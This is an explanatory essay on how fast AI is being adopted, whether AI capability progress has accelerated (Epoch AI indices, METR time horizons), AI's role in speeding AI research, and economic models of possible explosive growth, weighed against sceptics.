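ChatGPT is usually the last entry on newer versions of the chart, because analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. Four years later, its effect on work looks more gradual. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% do in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily.

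The two surveys are compatible, because a corner shop counts as much as a supermarket chain in the share of businesses using AI, and some employees use chatbots that their employer never bought. Gallup's own figures are more revealing, because they show the familiar difference between having a technology and using it heavily. Only about three in ten of those who use AI at work do so every day.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds a theory on this difference. According to a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for a talk by Narayanan, the essay argues that even if AI proves transformative, its impacts will unfold slowly, because developing new methods, building products with them and adopting those products are separate steps. A better model can arrive overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, train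 its staff, rearrange their work and settle who is liable for mistakes.

People who argue that institutions adapt slowly cite the electric motor as their main precedent. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and only about half in 1920. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the whole factory, which mostly had to wait for new buildings and new managers.

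In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, Narayanan calculates a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875%. Use has grown since, so the figures are out of date, but the calculation still explains how a popular product can barely affect output.

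Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, adds that the tasks easiest to turn into benchmarks tend to be the least like real professional work, so high scores would exaggerate how ready a system is for the job. Prospect magazine gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

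The Mayo Clinic is a single, unusually rich hospital, and its experience only partly supports the theory. It adopted AI quickly, and the prediction that AI would replace the doctors failed for reasons other than slow diffusion.

Critics doubt that older technologies are a good guide to AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Scott Alexander and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project in 2025, argued that individuals don't wait for their institutions, and that many doctors, lawyers and programmers were using chatbots well before their employers had a policy. Users also need no new wiring or buildings, since they can use AI on a phone or computer they already have.

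The critics' most important argument is that AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft the training material and answer the staff's questions. As it improves, it may take over more of that work. If so, future lags would be shorter than past ones. It couldn't make a regulator or a jury trust it, however, and in medicine or aviation the lack of that trust may cause most of the delay.

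Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about the first four years. Only a quarter of businesses use AI, and only 16% of employees use it daily, even though it is so cheap. Their case for the coming decades is weaker because it depends on people continuing to do most of the adapting.

### Is time-to-adapt a better measure than the DPU?

Time-to-adapt is how long people or institutions need to become competent with a new technology and adjust their rules to it. It is better defined than the Die Progress Unit in one way, because researchers can observe people learning. But the term covers several different delays, and Teller's estimate of ten to fifteen years combines them, so it means little without a definition of what counts as having adapted.

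For individuals, researchers could narrow the test of living independently to a single device and measure the time until half of its owners can use it unaided. For companies, they could measure the time until output per hour is clearly higher than before the company bought the new equipment. The two times could differ greatly for the same machine.

Institutional adaptation is harder to measure, because a law can pass without working. Tracking the harm a technology does per unit of use is one way around Ogburn's problem of deciding when a rule is overdue. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 5 in the mid-1960s and little more than 1 by 2019. By that standard, Americans were still adapting to the car a century after it arrived, though the series can't separate the effects of better laws and driving from those of better cars and hospitals.

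Telling whether people are falling behind requires knowing both how long they take to adapt to a new technology and how often technologies that demand adjustment arrive. Counting those arrivals raises the same problems as counting milestones. A survey could avoid the count by asking a sample of adults every year how many hours they had spent learning to use new tools and systems, and which older skills they had stopped needing. If the hours rose from decade to decade, the burden of adapting would be growing, whatever the inventions were. No such survey seems to go back to the 1920s or even the 1970s, so there are no earlier answers to compare with today's.

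## Is AI progress itself accelerating?

In 2024, AI systems began to improve two to three times faster on tests of mathematics and programming, around the time companies introduced models that reason step by step before answering. Most measures have since risen at a steady rate, though an investigation in autumn 2026 found signs of a second speed-up. Researchers can give dozens of models the same questions, so their data are much better than estimates of ancient population, but it is less clear what a higher score means outside the test.

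### Four measures and eight curves

The fullest study of the question is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The study followed the best models on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks (standard tests for AI), combined on one scale | Yes |
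| METR time horizon | How long a software task a model can complete | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several benchmarks, from school competitions to research-level problems | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. For the mathematics index it used the formula

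chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, the second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the third could bend once, at any date. The other five steepen continuously, and the steepest is a hyperbola.

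A flexible curve can match old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its forecast error over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

On the three measures that sped up, the pair of lines predicted best. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth and a steeper line means faster exponential growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, but Epoch AI could also easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

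The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can therefore train models on these subjects by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model automatically for each success. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to reasoning itself. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the same time. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the bend in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

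In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models lie close to a straight line, so progress seems to have sped up once rather than continuously. Garfinkel proposed a similar pattern for the Industrial Revolution.

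### Why the choice of curve matters

Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Suppose, for example, that a score rises by 6 points a year for eighteen months, then by 14 points a year for another eighteen. Three smooth curves can match that score at the start, midpoint and end.

| Points gained since the start | After 2¼ years | After 3 years (today) | 6 months from now | 1 year from now | 2 years from now |
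|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | 20 | 30 | 37 | 44 | 58 |
| Quadratic | 18 | 30 | 40 | 51 | 77 |
| Exponential | 17 | 30 | 42 | 58 | 107 |
| Hyperbolic | 17 | 30 | 45 | 72 | 450 |

Over the three years of data, the curves are never more than 3 points apart, which is about the margin of error on a single leading model's score. Two years later, the highest forecast is nearly eight times the lowest, and three months after that the hyperbola reaches infinity. A six-month test can rule out the worst curves, but it provides little evidence about 2028.

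*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI has no scale on which one point always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving faster. The objection matters for Epoch AI's index because record-setting models scored between 126 and 138 before reasoning and between 137 and 162 with it. If points above 137 are easier to gain, steady progress would look like a speed-up.

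At least the sudden jump seems real. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than a month later. R1 scored nearly 7 points higher than V3, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon measures AI ability in hours of human work rather than abstract points. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

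As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

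The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, because agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A four-hour task here is one that a new hire could do in four hours, and someone who knows the project might finish it much sooner.

GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5 at 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5.3 hours. The estimated doubling time depends on the date from which the trend is measured.

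| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

This is superexponential growth over the whole period, but the 2024 figure depends on a small number of models and on METR's choice of tasks. With its earlier set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, or about tenfold growth a year.

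Forecasters have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low, but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

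The range is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of those. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the frontier's progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

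The growth trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change only if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones, for example because METR hired better people for the harder tasks.

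Equal percentage gains may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models went through this easier range in 2024, so part of that year's apparent acceleration may come from the scale. By the same reasoning, the growth since then is more impressive than it looks.

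METR published new results in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

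### More chips, but slower growth

Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and its growth rate has fallen, although the amount added still rises every year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

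AI capabilities began improving faster as the growth of computing power slowed, so chip sales alone can't explain the speed-up. Companies also changed how they used the chips, and newer chips suit AI agents better. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year. One company can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but the whole industry can't.

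### AI systems that help build AI

AI doing AI research could lead to a more lasting acceleration. Vinge described this feedback in 1993, and people in the field now call it recursive self-improvement.

AI companies use their own systems heavily. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days' work for each day of work its human researchers do. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, though it thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

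Neither figure measures the speed of research. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a project, and AI makes that part eight times faster. The whole project then takes 65% as long, so research goes about 1.5 times faster. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

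The strongest evidence for a second speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

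When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Public scores in Epoch AI's September data suggest one reason. The table compares the best model in early 2024, autumn 2025 and June 2026.

| Gain in points per year | Early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from any company | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Best Anthropic model | 13 | 22 | 1.7 |

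In autumn 2025, Anthropic's best model was about 3 points behind the leader, and by June 2026 it led, so part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Both ratios also somewhat overstate the acceleration, because a new record came in June and none followed by mid-August.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the acceleration isn't visible in public models alone but is clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That requires the speed-up to continue, and one year of data can't show that it will, for the same reason that the four curves in the example can't be told apart.

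Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and although AI wrote most of its production code, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leading executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International.

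Both statements may be true, because AI research may be getting harder, as chip research did under Moore's law. AI could then help a lot and still only keep progress steady. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, so DeepMind's case is only slight evidence against a general second speed-up.

### What the curves mean in mathematics

Some of the most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics, and matrix multiplication shows how sudden the change was. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers. Since 1969, mathematicians have looked for methods with a smaller exponent. They had lowered it to about 2.376 by 1990, but over the next 35 years they lowered it by less than 0.005.

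The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell by 0.12 in 2026. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). On this measure, progress accelerated sharply and then ended permanently.

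The practical effect may be much smaller, because the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large. Programmers never adopted the record-setting methods of previous decades, because those methods beat simpler ones only on matrices too big for any real computer. Engineers still have to find out whether the new method saves time at ordinary sizes.

Mathematics also shows that a model can achieve a lot with a low success rate when failures do little harm. In October, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. A success rate of about 9% would look poor on a benchmark, but a company can try thousands of problems at once and keep only the proofs that work. This wouldn't work in surgery or accounting,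 where failed attempts can't simply be discarded.

### From test scores to finished work

Even in AI research, models do much worse on everyday work than on tests. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably two or three hours. METR had already estimated in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

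The gap is far wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of horizons at 80% success with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's best agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

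The comparison somewhat understates what the models can do, because METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed, while some real research tasks are impossible or badly described. If nobody can do a fifth of an office's tasks, no worker can complete more than 80% of them. The benchmark estimates are also partly extrapolated from Epoch AI's index. Naam is still right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to ordinary work.

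Epoch AI found a similar gap in November 2026, when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. A model can gain many points and still fall short of such a standard, and then a small further gain can make it worth using. Daily life may therefore change little while benchmark scores are rising quickly and change a great deal after they level off, especially as people take years to adopt new tools.

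## Could AI make economic growth accelerate again?

World output is still growing at about 3% a year, even though AI is improving rapidly. Some economists think AI could make growth ten times faster by restoring a feedback loop that operated for most of history, but most expect a much smaller effect. They disagree partly about how quickly AI will improve, but more about what would limit growth in an economy where machines did most of the work.

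### Output that buys workers

In Kremer's loop, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke down in the richer countries from about 1880, when families began to have fewer children. In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, the starting point for much of the current debate, Tom Davidson argues that AI could restore it. New ideas would lead to better and cheaper AI systems, which would act as extra researchers and produce more ideas.

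In a shorter account for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrates the change with laptops. If someone made a billion excellent laptops and gave them to the workers who needed them most, output would rise. Another billion would help less, and after ten billion, more laptops would hardly help because nobody would be left to use them. But if AI systems could do any work a person can do on a laptop, a factory could produce the users as well as the laptops.

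### A minimal growth equation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reduce the loop to two equations:

output = A × K^β

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (including AI workers), and R is spending on research. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to more machines. In the second equation, c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

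Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on machines and another fixed share on research. If output doubles, the stock of machines eventually doubles, which multiplies output by 2^β. Research spending also doubles, and technology improves by a factor of 2^(λ/φ) before its growth falls back to the old rate. λ/φ is about 0.32 in Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy, so technology improves by a factor of about 1.25. The table shows the product of the two effects.

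| Who does the work | β | A doubling of output eventually supports |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.3 | 1.54 times the original output |
| AI workers, with some other inputs scarce | 0.68 | 2 times |
| AI workers, with every physical input growing | 1 | 2.5 times |

Below 2, the feedback fades, and growth depends on something outside the loop, such as a rising population. Above 2, each round of growth produces a larger one, and output grows hyperbolically. This happens when λ/φ + β > 1.

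The faster ideas get harder to find, the higher β must be for growth to accelerate. If φ were twice as large, λ/φ would be 0.16 and β would have to exceed 0.84. But if β is 1, growth accelerates however quickly ideas get harder to find, as long as more research still helps a little. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends largely on whether β could get close to 1. For that to happen, all the machines' inputs, including land, energy and minerals, would have to grow along with the machines.

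### Why stagnation is plausible too

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it every two to three years. Electrifying Britain and the United States took about seventy years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken about seven at ten times the speed.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He combined a probability of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a probability of over a third that it would then cause explosive growth. AI progress since 2021 has made the first figure look low, but it is much weaker evidence about the second. If human-level AI were certain to arrive in time, the same reasoning would put the probability of explosive growth at no less than a third.

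Davidson also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every fifty years, or growing 1.4% a year. The same theory leads to both outcomes. Steady growth has so far required more and more researchers, so if population growth slows and AI researchers don't make up the difference, income growth should slow too.

### Three drivers and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three ways in which AI could cause explosive growth. One is the feedback through research in the equations above. Another is that the AI workforce could grow quickly even if technology stood still. They estimated in 2023 that hardware able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. If software could use that hardware as efficiently as the brain uses its own, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. This growth would be explosive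 by Davidson's definition, but it would be exponential, so its rate would not rise.

That result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, which is within the range of expert estimates, the hardware costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. Hardware would first have to become ten times cheaper, which takes about eight years if prices halve every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots.

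The remaining driver is a one-time jump in output as AI takes over many tasks within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains would be enormous, and rival countries would want them |
| Land, energy or other inputs will run short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation will take many decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so even slow automation could end in a surge |
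| Companies won't be able to make AI do reliably what they want | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter |
| Research will prove harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas |
| Official statistics will miss the gains | Competent agencies are unlikely to make such large errors |
| People will prefer goods made by people | This underrates AI that could really replace workers |
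| Earlier technologies didn't cause an explosion | None could replace labour so widely |
| Physical limits will stop growth | Nobody has shown that they would do so soon enough |

Erdil and Besiroglu think most of these nine objections are individually unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but at least one could still be right. If the objections were independent and each had a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that several would succeed or fail together, which lowers that chance. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

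### When a few tasks stay slow

The most important objection is that a few slow tasks can limit everything else. Imagine a workshop that makes one product at a time, in ten one-hour stages with one worker at each. If AI then does nine of the stages instantly, a product takes one hour instead of ten, so output rises tenfold. If the nine idle workers join the tenth and split the remaining work perfectly, a product takes six minutes, and output is a hundred times the original level.

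| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Output if idle workers can't help | Output if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

In Erdil and Besiroglu's general formula, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks that people still do. ρ is negative, and it is lower when abundance in one task does less to make up for scarcity in another. The workshop has a ρ of −1, which is within the range they consider realistic. If people kept a quarter of the tasks and ρ were −2, output would rise only eightfold.

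The growth rate also depends on how long the rise takes. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but only 6% if it takes eighty. If AI takes over another 1% of the work every year, people in the workshop would see little sign of an explosion for most of a century. Growth in the last column of the table would average 2% a year for the first decade, 15% a year as AI's share of the work rises from 80% to 90%, and 67% a year as it rises from 90% to 99%.

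These figures overstate AI's effect because they assume that people whose work is automated can do any work that remains, and that AI works instantly and for free. In practice, typists can't replace surgeons, and AI takes time and money to run. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent AI workers, fewer than the American labour force.

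The workshop also helps explain why cheap computing has changed the growth rate so little. A machine that does one stage in a hundred can't save more than 1% of the time, however fast it gets. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

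In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how such "weak links" have shaped American growth. They found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Most of the growth therefore came from handing more tasks to fast-improving machines. The estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

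Jones and Tonetti then projected their model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion notably slow. According to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to them on the blog Bayesian Investor, growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because automation could happen earlier than they assume.

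Weak links, the tasks that machines can't yet do, seem to limit growth, and they make an early growth explosion much less likely. They don't rule out a later one, because growth in the model still explodes once machines can do the last few tasks.

### Can research go faster than its experiments?

Research also has slow tasks. Analysing results faster doesn't shorten the five years a trial spends following patients. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project's time, even instant thinking would make the whole project at most five times faster. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments and run more of them at once, but they would still need laboratories and materials.

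Most experiments in AI research run on computers, and companies must divide their budgets between researchers and chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In their basic model, more researchers could, so a huge AI workforce would speed up research even with a fixed supply of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, they found that extra researchers couldn't make up for the shortage. Data on four companies over ten years aren't enough to determine which result is right.

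*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further possible bottlenecks, including training data, the computing power needed to train and run models, and any research tasks that still need people. Adding researchers may also help less and less, although most growth models assume that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that assumption implausible for very large numbers of researchers, because they have to divide a problem into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. It still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

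*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. When AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other fields, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Whether it will is much of what Jones and Tonetti dispute, and AI companies still rely on people for many parts of software research.

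### Power stations and laws

Energy and land limit how far output can grow, but that limit is distant. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that roughly a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Output could therefore grow by a factor of about 100 even without more efficient use of land or energy. At 30% a year, that would take less than eighteen years, so explosive growth could happen but be brief.

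The more immediate limit is how fast people can build the infrastructure for AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. Completing 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, and starting the projects due after that, would cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railway or electrification booms. Access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites already matters as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips.

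Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years, so 30% is only twice a rate already achieved. AI could also help with the building. But China was catching up with richer countries, and the whole world would have to grow faster than China did, using technology nobody has used before.

Regulation could also keep some tasks slow. A law requiring a human doctor or judge to approve every decision would create a bottleneck even if AI could do the job perfectly. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last for decades, and cite Britain's attempts from the 1780s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. But the British government wanted its own factories to use the machines, so nuclear power is a better precedent for restrictions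 at home. Strict rules slowed that valuable technology for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI would be harder to restrict because the economic and military rewards would be much greater.

### Two sceptics

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the growth assumptions behind forecasts of superintelligence. He mainly disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration, though some of his argument applies to them too.

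Thorstad argues that an extraordinary growth forecast needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing an explosion is possible isn't enough. The explosion would have to last through many doublings, and rapid growth often levels off, as world population growth did. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

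It is fair to ask anyone who *expects* an explosion to meet the burden of proof, but this demand has less force against Davidson, who says only that one is plausible. The fishing argument is weaker, because φ in the growth equation already represents ideas getting harder to find. Each researcher can find fewer ideas every year while the total found each year grows, provided those ideas bring in enough money to fund enough new researchers. Thorstad's examples come from a period when this couldn't happen, because nobody could buy more people.

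Magnus Vinding, another philosopher, gives several empirical reasons for doubt in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. He notes that most economists don't expect such an explosion, that innovation has slowed, that Moore's law is ending and that growth in the power of the largest supercomputers has slowed since about 2013. Many machines are also near their physical limits. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so they can't become ten times more efficient.

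Vinding thought that the rapid growth in computing power for training AI had stopped after 2018, but companies have since bought far more. Efficiency does have limits, but explosive growth depends mainly on multiplying machines and workers. The economy could grow tenfold by using ten times as many motors, even if each motor were no more efficient.

Vinding's best argument is that machines have long helped to build better machines. Vinding quotes Naam's example of Intel, which used its own chips to design faster ones without runaway growth. And if a million AI programmers appeared tomorrow, chip factories and power stations would become the bottleneck. An intelligence explosion would then depend on whether the whole economy could grow explosively. But Intel still needed human engineers at every stage, so its history shows what happens when machines do part of the work, as they do now, and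 is weaker evidence of what would happen at a company that needs no people.

### What the boom has done so far

The boom in data-centre building has raised American GDP by much less than the amount spent on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which the boom never happened. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because roughly one percentage point went on imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it. Higher share prices also led people to spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

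That boosts spending, but the feedback loop starts only when AI itself helps the economy produce more. The spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. Furman leaves productivity gains out of the calculation because the signs of them are "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also finds only small effects on productivity so far, and attributes the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

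This shows that an explosion is not already under way, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s. In the workshop, output would have risen by only a few per cent by this stage whether or not an explosion was coming.

### What economists expect

Some of the disagreement among economists comes from the numbers they put into the same sum. In simplified form,

gain in total factor productivity = share of work that AI changes × average cost saving on that work

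If AI cuts costs by 15% on 5% of the economy's work, productivity rises by 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. If it cuts costs by 25% on 28% of the work, productivity rises by 7%, or about 0.7 points a year. The first is roughly Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast, and the second is roughly Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's from the same year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* confirms that both forecasts used the same formula with different assumptions. The formula counts only savings on existing work, so it leaves out any further gains from AI speeding up research.

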